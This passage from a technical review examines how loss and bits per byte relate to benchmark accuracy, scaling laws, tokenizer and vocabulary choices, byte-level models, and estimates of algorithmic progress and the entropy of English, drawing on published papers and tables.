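On some tests, the decision term predicts accuracy better than the whole loss does. Across the TokEval tokenizers, its rank correlation with accuracy on ARC-Easy was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for the whole loss. On HellaSwag, the figures were −0.94 and −0.81. On MMLU, the decision term had no advantage (−0.43 against −0.47). Evaluators who use loss to predict multiple-choice accuracy should therefore consider rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1, which removes the format term.

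### How both findings can hold

The strong correlations come from models whose losses differ widely. In Tan and colleagues' results, Falcon-H1-0.5B's average loss is 65% higher than Gemma-4-31B's. By contrast, 24 of Meister's models with similar vocabulary sizes had losses that differed by less than 3% on multilingual text.

A narrower range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. If s is the spread in scores that loss explains and e is the remaining scatter, the size of the correlation is

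$$|r| = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

Huang and colleagues' correlation of −0.93 and typical error of 3.1 points imply that loss explained a spread of about 7.8 points. If another group of models followed the same line with the same scatter, but their losses were only a tenth as spread out, loss would explain a spread of only 0.78 points and the correlation would fall to about −0.24. Schaeffer and Koyejo found similar correlations for MBPP, HumanEval and GSM8K.

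Their correlations alone are therefore weak evidence against using loss to compare a small model with a much larger one. Splitting the loss into format and decision terms gives stronger evidence about tokenizers, since it shows that most of the differences in BPB are in a part of the loss that multiple-choice accuracy does not measure. It is less clear how far this applies to larger models, because the TokEval models trained on only about 10 billion tokens and many of their scores were near chance.

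### Four models from three companies

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) makes it possible to compare loss with test scores for large models from different companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, tested four base models with the same software and reported their BPB on the Pile's test text alongside 31 task scores. These are some of the results, with task scores in percent:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V2 | Qwen2.5 72B |
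|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPB on the Pile | 0.542 | 0.548 | 0.606 | 0.638 |
| HellaSwag | 89.2 | 88.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 41.5 | 40.0 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 87.1 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| MATH | 49.0 | 61.6 | 43.4 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 65.2 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 72.5 | 90.1 | 81.4 | 89.2 |

Only three of the seven tests in the table rank the four models in the same order as BPB: HellaSwag, NaturalQuestions and PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. Llama has the lowest loss but trails DeepSeek-V3 on 22 of the 31 tasks, leads on eight and ties on one.

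Loss was a better guide to capability when both models came from the same company. DeepSeek-V3's loss was about 10% lower than DeepSeek-V2's, and it scored higher on 26 of the 31 tasks. Llama's loss was 15% lower than Qwen's, but Llama scored higher on only 15 tasks, while Qwen did on 14 and they tied on two. Counting tasks is a crude comparison because several tasks overlap, but a 15% lead in loss would be very large by the standards of the earlier comparisons.

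One likely reason is that the Pile is mostly English and has relatively little text resembling exam questions, while many of the 31 tasks involve Chinese, mathematics or code. This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that the text has to match the task. Another possibility is that some developers trained on material similar to the tests, which would raise scores without lowering loss on the Pile. Loss on the Pile may also be unreliable, because the collection has been public for years and the models may have seen different amounts of it. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

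The same report shows that models with the same loss can score differently even when they share a tokenizer and training data. DeepSeek trained a 15.7-billion-parameter model twice, once normally and once with the additional objective of predicting the token after the next one. Both versions had a BPB of 0.729. The second scored higher on eight of nine tasks, including 31.4% against 25.4% on GSM8K and 26.8% against 20.7% on HumanEval. The HumanEval difference is only ten problems out of 164 and could be luck. The GSM8K difference is about 80 problems out of 1,319, which is harder to dismiss, although DeepSeek reported only one training run for each version.

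DeepSeek's next major report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares three of the company's base models on 24 tasks but no longer includes BPB in the comparison. Tokenizer differences would not have prevented this, because V4 uses V3's tokenizer with a few special tokens added.

### Why loss comparisons rarely reach frontier models

When a developer doesn't publish a model's loss, outsiders need the model's probabilities to measure it. They can compute these from downloadable weights, but running the largest models is expensive. The largest of Tan and colleagues' 80 models has 36 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose base model DeepSeek compared in its report, has 1.6 trillion.

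Companies that keep a model's weights private usually sell access through an interface that returns generated text. Some interfaces also return probabilities, but often only for the generated tokens and a short list of alternatives. Computing loss requires the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies, including unlikely ones.

An evaluator could work around this by submitting the beginning of a document, asking for one more token, and looking up the real next token's probability in the list. This takes one request per token, and it fails on the tokens that contribute most to the loss. If the listed tokens have a combined probability of 95% and the real one is missing, the evaluator knows only that its probability is at most 5%, so its loss is at least 4.3 bits, with no upper limit.

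Even with full access to a finished product's probabilities, its loss would not be comparable with a base model's, because post-training changes those probabilities. Huang and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models for this reason. Given the first half of a news article, a chat model might assign more probability than before to a summary or a question about what the user wants, so its loss on the second half could rise even as it becomes more useful.

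A company could avoid this problem by publishing the loss of the base model behind each product. It is uncertain how well that loss would predict the finished product's abilities. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence of such a link for mathematical reasoning, but only in Meta's LLaMA models.

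## Scaling laws fitted in tokens and in bytes

Developers use Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. The law depends on the tokenizer in two ways, because they measured loss per token and counted the training data in tokens.

### Converting the law term by term

Let T be the number of bytes per token and S the number of bytes of training text. The number of training tokens D is then S/T, and dividing the loss by T ln 2 turns nats per token into bits per byte (BPB). With both changes, the law becomes

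$$\text{BPB} = \frac{E}{T \ln 2} + \frac{A}{T \ln 2} \times \frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,T^{\beta}}{T \ln 2} \times \frac{1}{S^{\beta}}$$

E and A shrink by the same factor. B shrinks less, because it gains a factor of T^β from the change in how the data are counted. The exponents stay the same. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give two sets of constants for this law: the original ones, and a later set from the research institute Epoch AI, which reanalyzed the same models to correct errors in the fit. At four bytes per token, they convert as follows:

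| | Original, in tokens | Original, in bytes | Refit, in tokens | Refit, in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 0.611 | 1.817 | 0.655 |
| A | 406.4 | 146.6 | 482.0 | 173.8 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 219.9 | 2,085.4 | 1,249.0 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

Refitting raised B fivefold, while changing the units only about halves it. Two papers can therefore report very different constants for reasons unrelated to tokenizers.

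The conversion is exact for models that already exist, because it only restates their results. It can't predict the results of training new models with a different tokenizer, because those models would use a different amount of computation per byte, have vocabulary layers of a different size and fit a different amount of text in their context window.

Wang and colleagues fitted the same formula, with FLOP per token in place of N, to byte-level models and to models with longer tokens, measuring text in bytes and loss in BPB for both. Comparing the two fits gives a rough test of whether the tokenizer changes only the units, in which case they would match. Without any special training techniques, α was 0.42 for the byte-level models and 0.46 for the others, β was 0.51 and 0.49, and E was 0.874 and 0.859. The values of A differ more, at 1,055 and 2,411, but the difference in α offsets this. For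 a model that uses 1.5 billion FLOP per token and trains on 20 billion bytes, the two fits give 1.090 and 1.096 BPB.

The small differences in the exponents may not come from the tokenizer. Wang and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with neither, one or both of two extra techniques. Across these four recipes, α for the models with longer tokens ranged from 0.34 to 0.49.

### Bytes per parameter

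The converted law also implies how much text a developer should train on when the tokenizer changes. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, or 6NS/T. If BPB depends only on N and S, a compute budget of C limits the product NS to CT/6, so doubling the bytes per token raises that limit as much as doubling the budget. The optimal amount of training text is then proportional to (CT)^(α/(α+β)). The exponent is 0.54 with the original constants and 0.49 with the refit.

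In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz and colleagues measured the two exponents separately. They trained 988 Byte Latent Transformers, which read and predict bytes but group them into longer latent tokens for the main part of the network. A new latent token starts where the difficulty of predicting the next byte exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold changes the average token length but not the number of parameters, so the researchers could set the average at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 bytes. They also trained 320 models with ordinary tokenizers.

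The models had 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters and trained on English web pages, with budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget and token length, the researchers trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took its lowest point as the best choice. For the latent models, the best number of training bytes was

$$S^{*} = 11.1 \times C^{0.475} \times T^{0.479}$$

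The two exponents are almost equal, as the converted law implies. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent of T is 0.458 to 0.500, far below the value of 1 expected if the best number of tokens did not depend on the tokenizer. The models with ordinary tokenizers gave exponents of 0.501 for compute and 0.446 for token length, with wider intervals.

Because both exponents are close to one half, a developer who switches to longer tokens should divide the savings about equally between a larger model and more text. The number of training bytes per parameter then hardly changes. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best ratio was about 60 bytes per parameter at every token length. In tokens, it depends heavily on the tokenizer:

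| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter at 60 bytes | Bytes per parameter at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 | 20 |
| Byte-pair encoding (BPE) | 4.57 | 13.1 | 91 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 9.7 | 123 |

The last column applies a rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper, which is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their tokenizer had about 32,000 entries. Llama 2's has the same number and averages 3.17 characters of English per token, while one of that size in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* averages 3.96. At these ratios, 20 tokens are 63 to 79 bytes, not far above 60. But a developer who applied the rule to a one-billion-parameter model with the SuperBPE tokenizer would use 123 billion bytes of text. For the same compute, the best amount would be about 86 billion bytes, with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. (Many developers exceed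 the best amount on purpose, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.)

The figure of 60 applies to English. Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment with single-language models and found best ratios of 58 bytes per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian, which needs about twice as many bytes as English for the same content. They also inserted dummy bytes into English text to double its length without adding information, and the best ratio rose from 62 to 91. It would have stayed at 62 if only bytes mattered and doubled to 124 if only information mattered. In models trained on six languages together, the best ratio was between 69 and 78 for every language.

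All of these results come from runs with the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The best learning rate usually depends on a model's size, so tuning the rate for each size might shift the ratio.

### Counting the vocabulary's parameters

Limisiewicz and colleagues' ratio also leaves out embeddings, the parameters that a model uses to read and output each entry in its vocabulary. Their BPE model with 966 million non-embedding parameters has another 279 million in embeddings. Counting these would lower its best ratio from 60 bytes per parameter to about 47, further below the 2022 rule, which counts all parameters.

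Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count can also change the exponents of a scaling law, which a change of units can't do. If every model's count is wrong by the same factor, only the coefficient A changes. But if every count is wrong by the same number of parameters, the relative error is much larger for the smallest models than for the largest, and the curve changes shape.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, measured how changes to the parameter counts affect the fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The models' sizes are ambiguous, and three ways of calculating them differ by up to 15.2%, but all three give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters from every model, which originally had between 42 million and 15 billion. α then ranged from 0.199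 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897, and the best ratio changed as compute grew.

According to Pearce and Song, this kind of error explains much of the disagreement between two estimates of how the best model size grows with compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues estimated C^0.73 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues later found C^0.50. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much data under the first estimate, while both would grow 3.2 times under the second. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embedding parameters and studied mostly small models, where embeddings are a large share of all parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' law to simulate models of those sizes, left out the embeddings and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74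 without.

The size of this error depends on the tokenizer, because a larger vocabulary adds more embedding parameters. In Pearce and Song's approximation, the embeddings for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens make up half of a model's parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000, they would make up half when the rest has about 80 million. A fit that excludes embedding parameters would therefore be distorted over a wider range of model sizes.

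### The best token length

If BPB depended only on parameters and bytes of text, longer tokens would always help, because they make each byte cheaper to process. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' experiments they helped only up to a point. These are the lowest BPB scores for four of their tokenizers, with bytes per token in brackets:

| Training compute, in FLOP | Characters (1.01) | Shortened BPE (3.71) | Full BPE (4.57) | SuperBPE (6.16) |
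|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 | 1.068 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| 10²¹ | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.876 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.858 |

The shortened version is the full BPE tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled. The disabled entries still take up space in the model, so both versions have the same number of parameters. Full BPE starts 1.7% ahead and ends slightly behind.

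The latent models showed a similar trend. According to the fitted formula, their best length falls from 3.69 bytes per token at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹. For ordinary tokenizers, the formula gives a steeper fall over the same range, from 4.1 to about 2.8.

The steeper figure is less reliable because it comes from only five tokenizers, and some of the trend probably reflects how quickly the character-level models, which started far behind, caught up. The latent models give better evidence because they always predict single bytes. Without training they would all score 8 bits per byte, whatever their token length. The researchers also fitted the formula to the smaller budgets and used it to predict the losses at the largest. The typical error was 0.0086 BPB when the best token length could change with compute, and 0.0115 when it was fixed.

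The shift is still small. Four bytes was the best of the six lengths tested at every budget from 10¹⁹ FLOP up, but its lead over two bytes shrank from 1.4% to 0.1%.

Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that shorter tokens help because the model does more computation for each byte. This increases the compute needed to run the model, but using a smaller model can offset the increase. Their 3.3-billion-parameter model with four bytes per token used about as much compute per byte as a 6.7-billion-parameter model with eight, and scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 68.6% for the larger model.

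### Larger vocabularies for larger models

*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (Tao and colleagues) seems to recommend the opposite. Larger vocabularies produce longer tokens, and the paper concludes that larger models should have larger vocabularies. The researchers gave their small models vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 entries, and wrote the cost of training as

$$C \approx 6\,(N_{\text{nv}} + Vd) \times H f(V)$$

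where N_nv is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, V the vocabulary size, d the width of the network, H the number of characters of training text, and f(V) the number of tokens per character. A larger vocabulary lowers f(V), but it adds Vd parameters and leaves the model with fewer examples of each rare token.

The extra parameters matter less in a large model. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' BPE models, vocabulary parameters make up 77% of the smallest model and 7% of the largest. Tao and colleagues found that the best number of vocabulary parameters grows with compute C as C^0.42, while the rest of the model grows as C^0.50. They predicted a best vocabulary size of 37,000 to 43,000 tokens for a model with 3 billion other parameters, and 212,000 to 231,000 for one with 70 billion, compared with the 32,000 in Llama 2 70B.

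Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three differences in method. They kept the resources used by the vocabulary nearly constant as they changed token length, so larger models gained nothing from being able to support more entries. They also tested tokens much longer than those of BPE vocabularies, which cover only about 3 to 4.5 bytes per token across different vocabulary sizes. Finally, they gave every model the same number of bytes as context during testing, whereas Tao and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, which favors longer tokens. These explanations are plausible, but Limisiewicz and colleagues did not test them separately.

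A different measure of loss would not remove the disagreement. Tao and colleagues used the unigram-normalized loss, and in their runs the best vocabularies were even larger when judged by bits per character.

The two recommendations can both be right for different decisions. A large vocabulary adds relatively less overhead to a large model, as Tao and colleagues argue. If that overhead is fixed or negligible, Limisiewicz and colleagues' results support using tokens of about three or four bytes in English, and slightly shorter ones as compute grows.

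However, Tao and colleagues' specific numbers are weakly supported. They tested one prediction by training two models, each with 2.87 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. The model with the recommended vocabulary of 35,000 averaged 48.5% on seven tests, and the one with 32,000 averaged 47.9%. No gain on any single test was larger than its margin of error. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that Tao and colleagues' own formula gives the two models almost the same loss, differing by 0.000045 nats per token. With more training data, the gain was larger, from 50.3% to 51.6% with a vocabulary of 43,000, but this was again one run for each vocabulary.

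Schaeffer and Koyejo also found that the published code mistakenly calculates the number of tokens per character from V/1000 instead of V. It therefore treats a vocabulary of 32,000 as a vocabulary of 32 and gets 0.73 tokens per character, while Tao and colleagues' formula correctly gives 0.25. When Schaeffer and Koyejo refitted the law with the actual token counts, the best vocabulary size for the tested budget fell from 35,000 to about 20,000. The corrected law fits the training losses about as well as the original.

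The refit's estimate of 20,000 is uncertain, because fixing the best vocabulary size anywhere from 10,000 to 64,000 fits the data nearly as well. The estimate did stay below 32,000 in all 60 refits that each left out one training run. Two other methods in Tao and colleagues' paper gave 39,000 and 43,000 for a model of about this size, but they rely on the same small models. The prediction for a 70-billion-parameter model extrapolates to a model about 60 times as large as any of these.

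### Scaling byte-level models

Wang and colleagues report that the best byte-level models use about 3.2 times as many bytes of text per parameter as the best models with longer tokens. Most of this difference seems to come from two training techniques used only for the byte-level models, so it doesn't necessarily contradict a constant ratio of bytes to parameters. The byte-level models processed four bytes at a time for the first 30% of training, which let them cover 1.9 times as much text in the same total number of steps. They also had extra embeddings for short sequences of bytes. The constants they fitted without either technique give about 52 bytes per parameter for byte-level models and 42 for the others at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

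Byte-level models seem to need proportionally less extra compute as budgets grow. If BPB depended only on parameters and text, a byte-level model would always need about four times the compute of a model with four bytes per token to reach the same loss. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared byte-level models with models that used Llama 2's tokenizer. The byte-level models needed 7.9 times the compute to reach 1.0 BPB, but only 2.3 times to reach 0.8. In Limisiewicz and colleagues' results, latent models with one byte per token trained with 10²⁰ FLOP used about 2.7 times the compute that models with four bytes per token needed to reach the same loss. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, they used 2.3 times as much.

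The extra compute that byte-level models need also depends on how they generate text. Lee and colleagues trained a second set of models by masked diffusion, in which a model fills in hidden parts of a text in any order instead of predicting from left to right. To reach 1.2 BPB, the byte-level versions needed 34 times as much compute as the token-level ones. They suggest that a single byte means little without its neighbours, which masking often hides.

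Lee and colleagues extrapolated their curves and estimated that ordinary byte-level models will match tokenized ones at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than six times their largest budget. For masked diffusion, the estimate is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such estimates depend heavily on the formula and models used. When extrapolated, Limisiewicz and colleagues' fit for ordinary tokenizers predicts that single characters will match BPE at about 10²² FLOP, close to Lee and colleagues' figure. But their fit for latent models predicts that one byte per token will match four at around 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times as much compute.

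## Forecasts built on loss

Forecasters estimate how much training compute a future model would need to reach a given loss, or how much an older method would have needed to match the loss of a newer one. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a small error in loss can cause a large error in these estimates.

### How a loss error becomes a compute error

Reducible loss is the part of the loss above E, the irreducible loss. If a developer always divides the compute budget C optimally between model size and data, the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues simplifies to a power law:

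$$L - E = k\,C^{-g}, \qquad g = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With their rounded constants, g is about 0.15. The compute needed for two different losses then has the ratio

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{L_1 - E}{L_2 - E}\right)^{1/g}$$

At g = 0.15, the exponent 1/g is 6.7, so a 5% error in reducible loss changes the compute estimate by about 38% (1.05^6.7 ≈ 1.38). A flatter curve makes the compute error larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models. At that value, the same 5% error in reducible loss changes the compute estimate by 69%.

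An error of the same percentage in total loss does more damage. Gundlach and colleagues turn Hoffmann and colleagues' law around to give the compute behind a loss:

$$C = \frac{5.4\times10^{19}}{(L-1.69)^{6.5}}$$

The law gives Chinchilla a total loss of 1.94 nats per token, of which 0.25 is reducible. A 1% change in total loss equals 8% of the reducible part and changes the compute estimate by about 60%.

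A forecaster can safely change the unit of loss by converting every loss, including E. Putting a loss measured with one tokenizer into a scaling law fitted with another can mislead. For example, Qwen's tokenizer cut WikiText-2 into 3.5% more tokens than Llama 3's. If a model had Chinchilla's total loss but 3.5% more tokens, its loss per token would be 1.87 instead of 1.94, and the formula would give a compute estimate more than seven times as large. The problem gets worse as models improve. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at large enough budgets, E dominates the loss so much that extrapolation stops being informative.

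### Forecasts inside one laboratory

A laboratory that forecasts the loss of its own models can keep the tokenizer and the test text fixed. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to smaller models, each trained the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured loss in bits per word on internal code that was not in the training data. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

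Using another unit would have multiplied every point on that curve by the same constant, so it would not have changed the forecast. OpenAI published a graph but not the fitted constants, so outsiders can't work out how large an error in compute the remaining gap would imply.

The shape of the loss curve is what matters inside a laboratory. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts the loss of larger training runs from smaller ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

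Even the published constants need care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They also found that the reported confidence intervals were too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500. Rounding the constants biases the predictions too. Using 0.34 and 0.28 for the exponents instead of 0.339 and 0.285 raises Chinchilla's predicted reducible loss from 0.228 to 0.247 nats, an 8% increase that is equivalent to a difference of roughly 70% in compute.

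Predictions from the original constants and from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit diverge further at larger scales. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the original constants predict a loss of 1.79. In the refit, E is 1.82, so no model could reach 1.79.

### Algorithmic progress from published perplexities

Researchers also use loss to estimate how fast training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered published results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of them they had everything the analysis needed: perplexity on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They then added the publication year, Y, to the scaling law:

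$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_{y}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{y}(Y-Y_0)}$$

The exponentials make a newer model behave as if it had more parameters or more data than it has. The ratio β_y/β is the yearly growth rate of this "effective data". The estimates of β_y and β were 0.036 and 0.040, which gives a ratio of 0.90. The same ratio for parameters was about 0.06. Together, these make effective compute grow at 0.96 a year on a logarithmic scale, which halves the compute needed for a given loss about every nine months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

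A rate like this, sustained from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues caution that they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

To account for differences between tokenizers, they fitted separate values of A and B for each test set, which removes any difference that applies to a whole test set. Most models tested on the same text also had similar vocabularies, typically about 10,000 entries for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. As a further check, they added a term for the logarithm of vocabulary size. With this term, the halving time was 8.0 months, with an interval of 4.0 to 17.1, and they concluded that tokenization made little difference.

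Vocabulary size is a poor guide to the number of tokens, which weakens that check. Switching from whole words to GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 entries, shrinks the vocabulary on WikiText-103 and enlarges it on Penn Treebank, but increases the number of tokens on both. A single coefficient on vocabulary size therefore can't correct for the switch on both datasets.

Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching from words to parts of words lowered a model's perplexity by about 30%, and they say this switch may exaggerate the progress around the time of the first GPT models. A 30% fall in perplexity from 20 to 14, for example, is a 12% fall in loss. In their fit, total loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute, so a 12% fall would otherwise take about 13 times the compute. If all the later models had this advantage and none of the earlier ones did, removing it would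 cut the 22,000-fold gain to about 1,700-fold and lengthen the average halving time over those nine years from 7.5 months to 10.

The true effect is probably smaller, because some later results, including GPT-2's published score on WikiText-2, are per word and so comparable with those of the older word-level models. In any case, 10 months is well inside the published interval.

Other changes in testing have effects about as large. In the fit, a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Undoing WikiText's odd formatting lowers it by about as much, and scoring text in larger steps, which saves compute on large models, can raise it by a similar amount. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of one 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, a drop equal to nearly four years of progress. Longer context windows may have lowered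 loss 10% to 60% as much as better algorithms did.

Ho and colleagues reply that testing procedures are unlikely to have become 10% more favorable every year. This is a good answer to concerns about gradual drift, but it doesn't address one-time changes such as the switch to subword tokens or the addition of Wikipedia to training data, both of which make progress look faster than it was.

### What later work revised

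Another objection, from Whitfill (2025) in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is that the fit assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. If laboratories with better methods systematically train on more data, or on less, the fit attributes to data some of the improvement that came from methods, or the reverse. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation between methods and data.

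For a hint about the direction, Whitfill compared Ho and colleagues' β of 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 from controlled experiments. The rate of progress is β_y/β, so the larger β would make it about nine times slower. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and one reason to discount it is that the two values measure different things. Ho and colleagues' main fit has no irreducible loss, so their 0.04 describes how total loss responds to data, while 0.37 describes only the part of the loss that data can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues' own law implies that total loss responds to data with an exponent of about 0.08 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, and about 0.02 for Chinchilla. Omitting the irreducible loss could therefore explain most of the discrepancy, and it would shrink β_y along with β, leaving their ratio roughly unchanged. Ho and colleagues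 got 8.8 months when they added an irreducible loss, but this is weak evidence because its fitted value was close to zero.

Gundlach and colleagues avoided inconsistent test conditions by training their own models, all on the same web text with GPT-2's tokenizer. The routine improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Reducible loss fell with compute C as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

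Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, this switch gives a 352-fold gain. A better division of compute between parameters and data multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold (2.1-fold a year), which differs from the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

These numbers are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. Raising or lowering the difference between the two exponents by a quarter puts the total anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Varying the assumed irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 nats changes the total much less. Gundlach and colleagues left tokenizers out of the total, partly because perplexity can't measure their benefit, but they cite an estimate that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%.

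If they are right about the transformer, the rate of progress depends on the baseline. The same series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency against LSTMs and nothing against ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how researchers could then mistake one old improvement whose benefit grows with compute for a steady flow of new ones. Forecasters usually multiply efficiency by compute, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if the gains depend on scale, better algorithms stop helping once compute stops growing.

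Better data may also account for much of the measured progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with the changes in public training data over roughly the same years. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress came from the data. Part of any gain from data on a test made of Wikipedia articles may reflect training text that resembles the test more closely.

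Estimates based on benchmark scores are mostly higher than those based on loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a common capability scale built from many benchmarks, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a published index of test scores. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of Ho's co-authors collects such estimates, uses updated data to give the 2024 result a much wider interval, and offers a new personal guess that includes post-training.

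| Performance held fixed | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Loss on one web collection, with one tokenizer | 2.1-fold |
| Common capability scale | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
| Index of test scores | about 60-fold |
| Co-author's overall guess, with post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The rows measure different things. A method that improves exam answers without improving prediction of Wikipedia text counts in the last three rows but not in the first two. The correction for tokenizers is small compared with a spread from 2-fold to 60-fold.

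### Irreducible loss and the entropy of English

Some forecasts treat E as the entropy of human text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats, or 2.44 bits, per token. If their data were plain English, and their tokenizer averaged between 3.17 and 3.96 characters per token like the two tokenizers of its size mentioned earlier, E would be 0.62 to 0.77 bits per byte. The refitted value of 1.82 nats gives 0.66 to 0.83 bits per byte, so the assumed token length affects the result more than the refit does.

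Older estimates came from human prediction. Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and in 1951 put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists later results, including 1.25 to 1.35 from Cover and King, who had people bet on the next letter. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites an upper bound of about 1.2 for general English and one of 0.99, from a neural network, for a collection of Wikipedia articles.

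The converted E lies near the bottom of Shannon's range, but the comparison is only rough. Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, which lowered his estimates because his subjects did not have to predict capitals or punctuation. They also saw at most 100 letters of context, and this raised the estimates.

*LLMZip* (2023) uses a language model's measured loss, in bits per character, as an upper bound on the entropy of English. Unlike that measured loss, E is extrapolated from models that never came close to it, so it can be too high or too low. On English encyclopedia articles from July 2026, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.56 bits per byte, below the whole range that the original fit implies. This result rules out reading 1.69 nats as the entropy of English in general, but it doesn't refute the constant itself, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained on a different mix of text. Gundlach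 and colleagues list fits from other datasets in which E ranges from 1.68 to 2.01 nats per token.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) propose a forecast of this kind, the Direct Approach, to bound the compute needed for AI that could transform the economy. They reason that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from human ones, the model must be at least as competent as the people who wrote the human ones. The method gives an upper bound because a model could be highly competent and still easy to recognize.

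The calculation uses the split of loss into entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence. If E is the entropy, L − E is the average evidence per token, in nats, that a text came from the model and not from a person. An ideal judge adds up this evidence until the odds reach 9 to 1, which is 90% confidence. Allowing for the one time in ten that the judge ends up wrong, this takes 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats on average. A human judge who learns s times more slowly needs about

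$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L-E}$$

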